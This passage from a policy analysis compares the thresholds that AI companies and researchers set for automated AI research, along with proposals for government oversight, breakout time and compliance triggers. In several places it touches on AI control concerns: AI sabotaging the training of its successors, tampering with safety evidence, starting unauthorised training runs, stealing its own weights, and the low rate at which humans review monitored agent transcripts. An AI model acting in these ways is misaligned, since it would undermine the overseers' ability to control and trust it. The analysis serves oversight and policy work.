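If a is larger than d, each improvement adds more research than the next one requires, so progress keeps getting faster even with the same staff and chips. If a is smaller, discoveries get harder faster than AI gets better at finding them, and progress slows unless the company adds people or computing. For example, if d is 0.5 and a is 0.7, AI that has become ten times as good improves about 1.6 times as fast as it did at the start. If a is 0.3, it improves only 0.6 times as fast.

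A company that starts using agents throughout its research could immediately double its pace of research even if a is smaller than d. That speedup would then fade as discoveries became harder. So an acceleration factor of 2, even if AI caused all of it, doesn't show that the feedback sustains itself.

Bottlenecks can also make *a* fall over time. Once experiments are the main limit, a self-sustaining loop can begin to fade. METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck in computing, data or new algorithms over the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it isn't confident in the conclusion. thezvi suggests that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but this extrapolation works only if *a* stays high enough as more of the research becomes automated.

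In the equation, *a* could be larger than *d* even if people chose every research goal, as long as AI made their work productive enough. Ball's weak recursion could therefore accelerate by itself, and good evidence that people remain in charge would not rule this out.

Growth in computing makes the two cases hard to tell apart from outside because it raises k. Progress can speed up for years while a is below d, then slow down when the company can no longer afford to expand. To tell which case applied, a regulator would need the acceleration factor and the growth in all computing used for research, including experiments and agents. A second doubling of the pace would be strong evidence that the feedback was sustaining itself if it took little extra computing, but much weaker evidence if it took ten times as many chips, even though the acceleration factor would be the same.

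## The thresholds AI companies have set for automated research

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each set thresholds for automated research in their safety policies. All three watch for AI that replaces researchers or greatly speeds up AI progress, but they chose different numbers. Anthropic set a lower number than OpenAI and promises a milder response.

### What each company measures

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, gives two ways to reach its threshold. The first is substitution, which means that Anthropic's models could do the work of all its research scientists and research engineers at a cost "within a factor of 5". The second is "dramatic acceleration", which requires Anthropic to observe or expect AI capabilities as a whole to improve at double a baseline rate. It must also be plausible that a substantial part of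 the doubling comes from automated research, rather than extra staff or computing, so that the trend would probably lead to even greater acceleration if it continued.

Doubling the rate of progress here means fitting two normal years of progress into one. Suppose that in a normal year a company trains with three times as much compute, and better algorithms make each unit of compute three times as effective. Effective compute then grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow 9 × 9, or 81, times in a year.

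Doubling every researcher's productivity would not meet the threshold. In the invented laboratory, with b at 0.1, it raised research output by only 7%. Anthropic (2026) clarified this in April, after readers pointed out that the earlier wording could mean doubling either researchers' productivity or research output.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for what it calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. The Critical level is fully automated AI research, shown by either a leading or a lagging indicator. The leading indicator is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is that AI produces a new generation of models, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of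 the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has one threshold for acceleration and one for automation. A model reaches the first when Google has used it to develop AI and AI progress has become substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the second when it could do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly the same total cost.

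| Threshold | Trigger | Compared with | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, substitution | AI could replace all research scientists and engineers at up to 5 times the cost | Current staff | Staff and cost |
| Anthropic, acceleration | Progress twice as fast, observed or expected | Rates without significant help from AI | Speed |
| OpenAI, High | Same effect as one engineer assistant per researcher | The researchers in 2024 | Staff |
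| OpenAI, Critical (leading) | Superhuman research-scientist agent | Human researchers | Capability |
| OpenAI, Critical (lagging) | New generation in a fifth of the time, for several months | Progress in 2024 | Speed |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Substantially faster progress after using AI | Historical rates | Speed |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI could do the work of any team improving AI, at similar cost | Existing teams | Staff and cost |

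Most of these thresholds are economic in form, based on staff, cost or speed. Only OpenAI's leading indicator tests capability alone, although the substitution and automation thresholds also depend on what AI could do, whether or not the company uses it that way.

None of the companies names a sum of money, but some of the thresholds can be converted into one. The hypothetical laboratory pays its researchers $1bn a year. OpenAI's High level is equivalent to giving each of them a research engineer as an assistant. This would correspond to a replacement cost of about $0.6bn a year if an engineer costs 60% as much as the average researcher, or $1bn if they cost the same.

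AI that replaced the laboratory's whole research staff for $5bn a year would meet Anthropic's substitution test, although no company would choose to pay that to save $1bn in salaries. The high cost limit gives earlier warning, because a 90% fall in the price of AI would bring the cost down to $0.5bn. Google DeepMind requires the cost to be similar, so its threshold would presumably not be reached until AI was almost cheap enough to use. But Anthropic's test also requires AI to be able to replace everyone. If AI could do everything except choose the research direction, the company would remain below this part of the threshold.

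### Anthropic's week in November

Anthropic changed its public position on the acceleration threshold within about a week. Early in November, it filed an amended prospectus for its planned share sale, stating that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic had not found that any current model exceeded the threshold. The company also admitted that it had sometimes been slow to notice a significant acceleration and might not notice a future one in time.

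On 6 November, the day after METR published its assessment, Ajeya Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. Cotra works at METR, but she was giving her own opinion. She took no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted version.

On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2. In the system card, a document on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. A day later the company amended its prospectus again, and the new text, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026), said Anthropic had determined that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Zinner points out that both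 documents can be right, because the system card concerns a single model and the prospectus concerns where the company's research is heading.

Investors can sue over misleading statements in the prospectus. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the offering could raise up to $64.4 billion for Anthropic and existing shareholders. Anthropic therefore has good reason to disclose a risk early. This makes the determination somewhat weaker evidence that progress has doubled, but it also makes Anthropic less likely to hide a doubling.

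### Is 1.9 close enough to 2?

METR's total factor is 1.9, with about 80% of the increase due to AI. If the causes are added together, AI's factor is 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 1.72. But causes of growth often multiply, in which case the 80% applies to the logarithm of the total speedup, and AI's factor is 1.9^0.8, or 1.67. The other causes then contribute a factor of 1.9^0.2, or 1.14.

| Figure | Low end of METR's interval | Central estimate | High end |
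|---|---|---|---|
| Total acceleration | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| AI-attributable, causes added | 1.40 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| AI-attributable, causes multiplied | 1.38 | 1.67 | 2.28 |

Every central estimate is below 2, but every range includes 2. The ranges for the AI-attributable figures are too narrow because they leave out uncertainty about whether AI caused 80% of the increase. If AI caused only half of it, the additive factor would be 1.45.

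The policy's wording mainly supports using the total rate of progress. Anthropic compares that rate with a baseline, then asks whether automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so AI doesn't have to account for all of it. Cotra also reads the policy this way, which makes 1.9 the figure to compare with 2. METR's 80% is then more than enough to make AI a plausible cause.

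But the policy requires progress to be double two rates at once, so auditors may still have to work out how much of the speedup is due to AI. The first is the fastest rate that Anthropic observed over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. The second is the rate Anthropic would "expect" in the absence of significant AI contributions. If that means the rate the company would achieve today without AI, METR's figures put it at about 1.18 times the old rate, since causes other than AI account for a fifth of the increase. Progress at 1.9 times the old rate would then be only 1.6 times the second rate, and it would have to reach about 2.4 times the old rate to be double. The policy's wording is ambiguous enough that two auditors could reasonably disagree about whether 1.9 almost meets the test or clearly fails it.

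METR's factor of 1.9 is relative to an average rate rather than the fastest earlier rate, and that average may include an unusually slow period. If Anthropic's best run of three generations was 20% faster than the average, the factor relative to that run would be about 1.6.

So Cotra's conclusion is hard to justify from METR's central estimate alone, but easier to justify given the word "expect" in the policy. A company that measures 1.9 and sees its unreleased models improving faster could reasonably expect to pass 2 soon, which is enough under the policy. Anthropic relied on the same word in its determination. The threshold can therefore apply before a company measures a value above 2, which is useful if safeguards take months to build, but outsiders must then judge a forecast as well as a measurement.

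The analysis that Anthropic promised after METR's report would need to state the speedup factor the company expects and when it expects to reach it. The sentence announcing the determination gave neither, so readers cannot tell whether the company expects to move 2.1 times as fast as before or 4 times as fast.

### How Anthropic changed the definition

Anthropic's current threshold is the latest of several. The company first added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it into two levels in March 2025. The lower level was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research, and the higher one was a dramatic acceleration in effective scaling. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower level, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

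Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The current version has no threshold for entry-level research, so the next step after ordinary reporting comes only when AI research may already be twice as fast. Anthropic notes that it might be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with lighter duties.

The July revision addressed the case in which AI only offsets a slowdown in progress. Discoveries might become so much harder to find that progress would fall by half without AI, while AI tools keep it at its old pace. Progress would then be twice as fast as it would be without AI, which many economists would probably have counted as a large effect. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because the pace might stay constant if the two effects continued to cancel out.

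That fits the threshold's purpose, which is to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. But the acceleration threshold would register no change even though the company in this example would depend on AI for half of its progress and its staff might understand much less of the research than before. If discoveries then became easier again, perhaps because of a new method, progress could double at once.

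Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Its revisions may well have improved the definition, but only Anthropic's board has to approve them, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the directors. A legislature that referred to a company's own threshold would therefore need to specify which version it meant.

### OpenAI's fivefold threshold

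OpenAI's lagging indicator requires much more acceleration than Anthropic's, and the difference is larger still because the acceleration must last "several months" before the indicator is met. OpenAI gives the example of completing a generation in four weeks, which implies twenty weeks at the 2024 pace. The framework doesn't define "several months". If it means six, AI would produce six and a half generations before the indicator was met, which would have taken 130 weeks, or two and a half years, at the 2024 pace. If it means three, AI would produce what would have taken fifteen months at that pace.

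*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the delay at roughly three years of progress. It takes "several months" to mean six and assumes that the pace jumps immediately to five times the old rate and stays there. These assumptions give two and a half years, slightly less than the post's figure.

The assumption of a sudden jump matters more, and it favours OpenAI. If the pace instead rose steadily from one to five times the 2024 pace over a year, the company would make three years of progress during that year and another two and a half during the six months at full speed, for a total of five and a half years of progress at the 2024 pace. A company that settled at four and a half times its old pace would never meet the lagging indicator.

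The post also argues that nobody could measure the indicator. OpenAI does not define a generational improvement or explain how to judge whether two are equivalent. The post cites Epoch AI's estimate of progress in training algorithms, which has a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, a threefold range. It suggests that a fivefold acceleration over a few months might fall within the measurement error.

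This goes somewhat too far. If both the old and the new rate had errors of that size, and the errors were independent, a measured factor of 5 would have an interval of about 2.2 to 11. An analyst could then be confident that progress had sped up, but couldn't tell whether the true factor was 3 or 8. A few months of data would give a wider interval than Epoch AI's long series, but errors that affect both periods in the same way would cancel out. So OpenAI could probably detect an acceleration of this size but could hardly show that the factor was 5.

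OpenAI could reply that the lagging indicator is only a backstop, since the leading indicator should come first. It also presents the High level as the point by which it must have made significant progress on the safety work needed for Critical. But the post argues that the leading indicator comes too late as well, because it requires AI to be better at research than the best people. OpenAI names no test for it either.

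The High level does come early enough, but OpenAI's published figures on its own agents do not show whether it has been reached. The agents work about three times as many hours as OpenAI's researchers, which is equivalent to three assistants per researcher if only hours are counted, but they fail at most tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. A good mid-career engineer would presumably finish many more of these tasks, but could not work on several at once.

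As an alternative, the post proposes that OpenAI halt development when METR's time horizon, measured at a 50% success rate, passes two months. Two months is roughly how long a good researcher needs to write a paper that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, would accept. The post describes the exact number as somewhat arbitrary and proposes that an independent body run the test.

A published time horizon would be much clearer than "generational improvement", but METR would first have to measure how long people take to do the tasks. If three people attempted each of fifty tasks lasting about two months, this would require 25 person-years of skilled work before METR tested any model. The time horizon also measures only capability, so it would not show whether a company had let AI do any of the long research projects it was capable of.

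### What the companies promise to do

Anthropic's plan for its threshold is mostly about security and monitoring. The company would complete ambitious research projects on protecting its models from the best-equipped attackers. It would keep central logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by people or AI, and irregular training data. It would also assess its models' behaviour systematically and make its own testers better at finding ways around its safeguards than the participants in its public bug bounty programme.

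The same policy includes a more demanding list of what every leading developer should do. Developers should be able to argue convincingly that neither a team backed by a powerful state nor their own employees, including the chief executive, could steal or misuse a model to cause catastrophe. They should also show that their models have not acquired dangerous goals, using evidence that accounts for the possibility that an AI system has tampered with it. Anthropic does not promise to meet these standards unilaterally.

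It promises to delay development in two situations. If it has, or will soon have, a model past the automated-research threshold, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close to having one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models have good safeguards, it will delay until its own are at least as good.

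Neither situation obviously applies after the November determination. Anthropic would need clear evidence that OpenAI and Google DeepMind were not close behind, or strong evidence that both had contained the risk. When the evidence is unclear, which is probably normal between secretive companies, the policy requires no delay, but Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances.

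This is a large change from the original policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The company now argues that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi replies that the new policy is a plan, not a set of commitments, and requires no check that a model must pass before release.

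Anthropic's argument gives a reason it might not want to pause, but no reason for a company to decide for itself whether its safety argument is strong enough. In its policy, Anthropic recommends that third parties judge such arguments across the industry. Its rules require an outside review when a risk report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, but it is unclear whether that requirement applies yet, because the November determination did not identify any current model as having crossed the threshold. UA.News reports that Anthropic is considering changes to the policy to preserve human control over the development of its most advanced models.

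OpenAI promises a stricter response. It requires stronger security controls at the High level. At the Critical level, it will halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. The halt could be short, because it ends once OpenAI has written and met its own standard. Fortune (2025) reported that the revised framework also has an exception for competition, under which OpenAI might release a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one.

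Cybersecurity provides a precedent for how OpenAI treats a Critical level. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a new model, Astra. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the finding as one reason to strengthen monitoring and containment during training. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September, the company paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. It then classified Astra as Critical and released it with restrictions on its cyber abilities.

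The threshold had a real effect, since delaying a large training run is expensive, and OpenAI acted before it was sure that the model had reached Critical. But the interruption lasted only weeks, and OpenAI decided when to end it. Restrictions on release would help much less with automated research, because the model can speed up OpenAI's own work even if no one outside the company can use it.

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework partly covers this case. Once a model reaches one of the research thresholds, the company reviews the argument that the model is safe before using it on a large scale inside Google, as well as before releasing it.

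### Removing the staff instead of measuring the speed

Acceleration thresholds all need a past baseline, which companies can define in different ways and which becomes less relevant each year. Another possible threshold would be based on how much progress would slow if a company removed all its technical staff and its AI systems continued with the same computing power. A company might cross it when progress would slow by less than half. Anthropic's substitution test is close to the extreme case, in which progress would not slow at all.

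This would measure something different from researcher uplift. In the invented laboratory, AI has doubled each researcher's output, so the uplift is 2, but the effect of removing the people depends on how well AI can replace them. If AI and people are interchangeable and each supply half of the research labour, removing the people would cut research output by about 7% when b is 0.1, or 19% when b is 0.3. If AI can do everything except decide which large training runs to start, removing the people would stop the research entirely.

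According to METR's figures, if Anthropic removed its AI systems, its pace would fall from 1.9 to about 1.18 times the old rate, a loss of 38%. These figures aren't enough to calculate how much it would lose without its staff. Anthropic's employees told METR that AI mainly assists people, which suggests that this loss would still be very large.

A staff-removal threshold would apply to a laboratory whose AI could run the research alone at the old pace, an acceleration factor of 1. It would not apply to a laboratory where people remained essential but worked five times as fast. A regulator worried about losing human control would care more about the first laboratory, while one worried about having too little time to react would care more about the second.

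To measure the loss directly, a company would have to give AI a random selection of its research projects, with no human help, and compare the results with similar projects that kept their staff. Both groups would need the same amount of computing power. The trial would have to last until the AI had used up the plans people had already made, probably at least one full generation of models. The company would also have to keep the AI from benefiting from new ideas produced by staff on the other projects. Asking employees to guess the loss would be much cheaper, but they would be guessing about a situation none of them has experienced.

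The trial would also create the risk that the threshold is meant to detect. UA.News reports that Anthropic does not currently expect to be able to let Claude design and build new frontier models safely without meaningful human oversight. A safer version would have AI build a small model from start to finish, in isolation and with a fixed amount of computing. That would show whether AI could carry out the whole process, but it would involve few of the rare, expensive decisions about large training runs, and AI may learn to make those well last.

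## Proposals to tie government oversight to automated research

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each decide for themselves whether they have crossed their own thresholds. Researchers, including some who work at these companies, have proposed thresholds that outsiders would set or check. The proposals from 2024 and 2025 were mostly for company commitments that regulators could later build on. Those from 2026 are addressed to governments and mostly call for reports and inspections before any limit on research. None of the proposals puts a money value on automated research, and the ones written for governments do not specify numbers for their thresholds.

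### Tripwires and speed limits

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) lists six abilities that should oblige a developer to have strong safeguards. One is the ability to automate AI research or speed it up dramatically. Each ability is a tripwire in an "if-then commitment." If a model has the ability, the developer must have the safeguards in place or delay its work.

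Karnofsky uses dollar figures to measure damage. An ability chosen as a tripwire should, without safeguards, carry a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing society more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. The safeguards should also be hard to build, like security that stops a capable attacker from stealing a model, because developers could adopt easy ones immediately and would not need a tripwire.

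He pairs tripwires with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that someone could in principle run within a year or so. For biological weapons, an AI model might have to guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making such a weapon. A model that passed might still be harmless in practice, but no better test would remain, so the developer should assume that it has crossed the tripwire. Developers can also design tests that are easier to run and that any model able to pass the limit eval would pass, so failing one suggests that a model has not crossed the tripwire.

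A limit eval for automated research would presumably give AI whole research projects and the computing power they need, then compare its results with those of a company's own staff. The test would not need a harmless substitute for the real task, because the company wants the results anyway. But by the time the company could run the test on a large scale, it would already be automating its research.

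Karnofsky expected companies to try out such commitments first and policymakers to learn from them. His sketch does not cover enforcement.

In Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), Tom Davidson sets a danger threshold at AI that could make software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23. He measures this progress mainly by how fast the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls. If that amount halved every twelve months in 2020–23, it would halve every four months at the threshold, falling to an eighth in a year.

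Davidson wants companies to pause before they reach that line, once they have made three years of software progress in 18 months and AI is plausibly the reason. To catch sudden jumps, a second warning sign would come from testing the company's AI on perhaps ten research tasks, chosen so that a model unable to do five of them could not speed up progress much. After either sign, the company would have to pause until it had protected its models from theft by governments and made sure that AI could not sabotage the training of its successors. An outside body would also have to approve major decisions, including any decision to improve capabilities rapidly.

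Davidson's danger line, a tripling of software progress, may be very close to Anthropic's threshold. In the earlier example, where computing and better algorithms each contribute a factor of three in a normal year, tripling software progress alone would multiply effective compute by 27 × 3, or 81. Doubling the overall rate of progress, Anthropic's threshold, gives the same figure. Davidson's warning sign, twice the normal software progress, would speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.5, the bottom of METR's confidence interval for Anthropic. These comparisons assume that computing and algorithms contribute equally. Whatever the split, Davidson would have the company stop, whereas Anthropic's plan is mostly security and monitoring.

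Davidson includes a speed limit among the safeguards. A company would work out how fast it could improve its AI while its safety tests and outside approvals still kept up, and promise not to go faster. It could exceed the limit to avoid falling behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor, or publish a new policy with a higher limit. In a close race, each company may well think its rivals are less cautious, so the first exception could apply most of the time. If a regulator set the same limit for every company, they would have much less need for that exception, at least within one country.

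*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) reports what the 20 participants in a two-day workshop generally agreed on. The paper has both Chinese and Western authors, which is unusual for a proposal on this subject. It defines two thresholds.

A developer crosses Threshold One when giving up its AI agents would reduce its research productivity more than laying off half of its engineers and researchers would. By then, its staff should thoroughly understand how its AI systems are trained, tested and shown to be safe. The staff should also have tools to detect agents that misuse computing power, for instance by starting a training run without permission.

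Threshold One corresponds roughly to a researcher uplift of 2. In the invented laboratory, AI has doubled each researcher's output, so removing either the AI or half of the people would halve the research labour. This puts the laboratory exactly at Threshold One, whatever the value of b. Kwa's estimate of 2.5 for Anthropic is above the threshold, and Redwood Research's 1.55 is below it. OpenAI's median researcher would have given up 40% of headcount to keep AI agents, which is just short of half.

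A developer crosses Threshold Two when its AI agents could reach catastrophic capabilities within about a year, with less than 100 times the training compute of leading developers and help from only a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. Catastrophic capabilities are those that could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. By then, developers should be quickly telling their home governments about any potentially catastrophic risks from AI-accelerated research, including risks from models they use only internally. They should also be able to stop the best-equipped attackers, and the AI itself, from stealing their software.

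Threshold One is much easier to check, since a company can at least ask its managers which loss would hurt more. Observing Threshold Two directly would require letting AI attempt the improvement. Clymer and colleagues think Threshold Two may never be crossed, and they call both thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action". So nobody is responsible for deciding when a developer has crossed one, and crossing one has no automatic consequences. Clymer and colleagues suggest governments may need continuous tests of internal models and new powers to intervene quickly.

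### Proposals addressed to governments

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop the tools needed to "pace" automated AI development. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, responded in August with a more specific meaning for the word. Pacing would start with specifying which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and setting thresholds for them after careful analysis. If a company exceeded a threshold, incentives would move its computing power and staff to other work, such as spreading existing AI more widely, building new applications, or making AI models and society safer.

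The institute does not set any of the numbers, and it leaves open which activities to choose and whether the government should influence where resources go. It recommends that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write guidelines on rapid capability growth, with a budget of at least $84 million a year.

A conditional rule of this kind could still help people agree. Many disputes about pacing come from different predictions of how far automation will go, and someone who expects little acceleration can accept a threshold they think no company will reach. Agreement gets harder as companies approach the round numbers that are obvious choices for a threshold. With METR's estimate for Anthropic at 1.9, accepting a threshold of 2 is now a substantial concession for a sceptic.

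The choice of which quantity to use as a threshold also depends on the response it triggers. If a company must move chips from internal research to serving customers, the computing its AI agents use for that research falls at once, and an auditor can see the change. With a threshold on the acceleration factor, it would take months to learn whether the move had slowed progress. The money value of automated research might not fall at all if a company complied by moving AI to safety work, because that work also produces value.

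A month later, in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) asked governments to start by getting better information. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Pachocki and Clark signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), so the paper does not commit their companies.

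The paper proposes stricter reporting and auditing for companies whose AI is at the frontier of research ability and for companies whose AI exceeds "some meaningful threshold" of that ability. Policymakers would set the threshold, weighing trade-offs that the paper does not resolve. The frontier test does not require a number, but it always covers at least one company, even if the leading systems are harmless. It could also miss a company whose AI is already dangerous but slightly behind the leading systems. A fixed threshold, by contrast, could cover every company or none.

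Chan, Winter and colleagues also want governments to consider limits on how much AI capabilities may increase within a given period. This is Davidson's speed limit, but enforced by a government. A limit of 20 points a year on Anthropic's own capability index would have allowed the company's earlier pace of about 15 points a year, but not its recent pace of 29. However, capabilities rise in jumps with each new model, and a company learns the size of a jump only after training. If a model scored 10 points above its predecessor after three months, the company would have used six months' allowance in three. It would presumably have to wait another three months before using the model, so in practice the limit would restrict the use of models that had already been trained.

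The paper proposes that governments prepare other measures in advance and activate them as evidence emerges. For example, data centres could have procedures for pausing particular AI research workloads, and some automated research systems might have to run in isolated environments. The paper also warns that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow every company except a favoured one.

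The newest proposal, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, has no numerical trigger. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) wrote it for Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. They use "handoff" to mean giving AI agents the research work, the review of that work, and the decisions about what to do next. They want the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence to set up a task force to write a minimum disclosure standard. Companies would then report directly to the government or through the safety reports that state and federal laws require.

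The proposed measures focus on review and decisions because AI already does so much of the work. Anthropic's monitoring systems flag about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. The systems flag only one or two transcripts in every thousand, so people read at most about one in a million of all transcripts. A threshold based on the value of automated research would not measure how much people review. Two laboratories could each get $1bn of research from AI, one with careful human review and the other with hardly any.

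Companies also have a strong reason to remove people from the process. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that its model's sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Without the waiting, a session would take about a fifth as long.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | AI can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research | The developer at first | Strong safeguards, or delay |
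| Davidson | Three years of software progress in 18 months, or success on a set of research tasks | The developer, with outside approval of later decisions | A pause until safeguards are in place |
| Clymer and colleagues, One | Losing AI would hurt more than losing half the staff | Nobody formally | Staff understand the safety-critical work and can detect misuse of computing |
| Clymer and colleagues, Two | AI could reach catastrophic abilities within about a year | Nobody formally | Disclosure to the home government, and strong security |
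| Institute for Progress | Thresholds still to be set | Left open | Incentives to move resources to wider use or safety |
| Chan, Winter and colleagues | Frontier research ability, or a threshold still to be set | Policymakers | Reports and audits, and possibly limits on speed |
| Pistillo and colleagues | No numerical trigger | A task force writes the standard | Regular disclosure |

### Leaving time to react

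A regulator that sets a threshold at the level it considers dangerous would have to notice the crossing immediately, which is unlikely. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* concludes that an extreme acceleration may be hard to detect or rule out in advance, because experts with different assumptions about how AI research works interpret the same data differently.

The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a similar problem. Besides forbidding Iran to have a bomb, they limited its nuclear programme so that it would stay at least a year away from having one. This interval, called breakout time, gave inspectors time to notice a violation and governments time to respond. Some people who want to pause AI development would set limits in the same way, by asking how long a developer would need to get from the permitted level to a dangerous one.

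The comparison is imperfect because AI that helps with research shortens the time to the next improvement, whereas a kilogram of enriched uranium does not speed up the enrichment of the next kilogram. Each step towards the danger level therefore removes more breakout time for AI than the same step would for uranium.

Chan, Winter and colleagues describe a simple model that shows how much this matters. It assumes that AI does all AI research and that a shortage of computing never slows it down. Software quality first doubles in 4.5 months, and each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. Progress is ten times as fast as at the start after about 17 months. The same assumptions give the time it takes to get from any pace *x* to a tenfold pace:

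t = 19 × (1/x − 1/10) months

The last column of the table assumes that the regulator needs six months to detect the crossing.

| Threshold, as a multiple of the starting pace | Months until the pace is tenfold | Months left when the regulator finds out |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10.8 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 7.6 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 4.4 | None |
| 5 | 1.9 | None |

Lowering the threshold from 2 to 1.5 triples the time left to act. OpenAI's lagging indicator requires a fivefold pace for several months. It would come too late in this model, because the pace would already have passed tenfold.

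This is a fast scenario, not a forecast. AI does not yet do all AI research, and the model depends on the returns to research effort, which must be above 1 for progress to keep accelerating. The paper cites central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, but two of the three uncertainty ranges extend well below 1. If the true value is below 1, progress would slow and there would be no breakout.

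The model also shows that thresholds based on a long period of past progress can be met too late. Suppose progress is steady until AI takes over all the research, and then follows the model. By the time a company had made three years of progress in 18 months, its current pace would be almost six times the old one, far above the threefold pace that Davidson considers dangerous. He allows a shorter test, one year of progress in six months, when AI is very likely to be the cause. The company would meet that test at about 2.8 times the old pace, just below the dangerous level. His separate test of research tasks is therefore important in its own right, because it can be met before the acceleration shows up in the record.

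Preparing safeguards adds to the delay from detection. Clymer and colleagues estimate that most of the safety practices they recommend take more than two years to prepare. No threshold in the table leaves nearly that much time, so crossing one can only activate safeguards that companies and governments have already built.

A low threshold also causes more false alarms. METR's alternative estimates for Anthropic range from 1.1 to 2.9, so whether a company crossed a threshold of 1.5 could depend entirely on the measurement method. Duties that start this early should therefore be easy to meet.

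The regulator would also occasionally have to lower a threshold chosen for its breakout time. If someone published a method that made AI research twice as efficient, every developer would be closer to the danger level, even though no model had changed. The regulator would then have to lower the threshold or reduce the computing power available for research. The FRONTIER Act's approach would rule out the first option, because it lets the regulator raise thresholds but not lower them.

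### Waiting until AI can do the compliance work

*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, argues that AI will soon do much of the work of complying with rules, such as testing models, watching for incidents and writing reports. Legislators could therefore pass a law now that takes effect only once AI has made compliance cheap. The paper calls such a condition an automatability trigger.

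One illustrative law would ban the export of AI models that would greatly help an untrained person engineer a pathogen. It would apply only to models trained with more than $10 million of computing and would take effect a month after the Secretary of Commerce found that a suitable automated test existed. The test would have to identify covered models with at most 1% false positives and 1% false negatives, cost no more than $10,000 per model, and be available to all companies on fair terms. It would also have to produce a summary that a person could check.

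A test with a 1% error rate can still mislead when few models are covered. If developers tested 1,000 models and 10 were covered, the test would correctly flag nearly all 10, but it would also flag about 10 of the 990 others, so about half of the flagged models would be false alarms.

Thresholds on compute or money limit the cost of a rule to rich companies. An automatability trigger instead limits the cost for every company, including small ones, and gives software developers reason to expect a market for compliance tools. Its main risk, which the paper acknowledges, is that AI may develop dangerous abilities before compliance becomes cheap.

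This risk looks serious for automated research. An AI would need to understand an AI research team's work to inspect it reliably, so AI that can do this may not arrive much before AI that can do the research, and the two might be the same model. Clymer and colleagues advise developers not to rely on AI to assess safety evidence unless they have a compelling reason to trust it. A company's own model would be a poor candidate for such trust when auditing the company's research.

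The automatability trigger works better for routine duties. Companies already meter the computing that their agents use, so software could probably compile a monthly report today, and the trigger would barely delay a reporting rule. Other duties could never meet the condition, because AI can't shorten a mandatory six-month wait before release or guard the door of a data centre. A sensible law might use the trigger to protect small developers from paperwork, but require companies above an acceleration threshold to comply immediately, whatever the cost.

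### Ball's objection to restricting AI-assisted research

Dean Ball supports laws that keep people in practical control of AI development, but he opposes any ban on using AI to improve AI. He regards weak recursion, in which AI is one input to better AI, as ordinary technical progress that has gone on for years.

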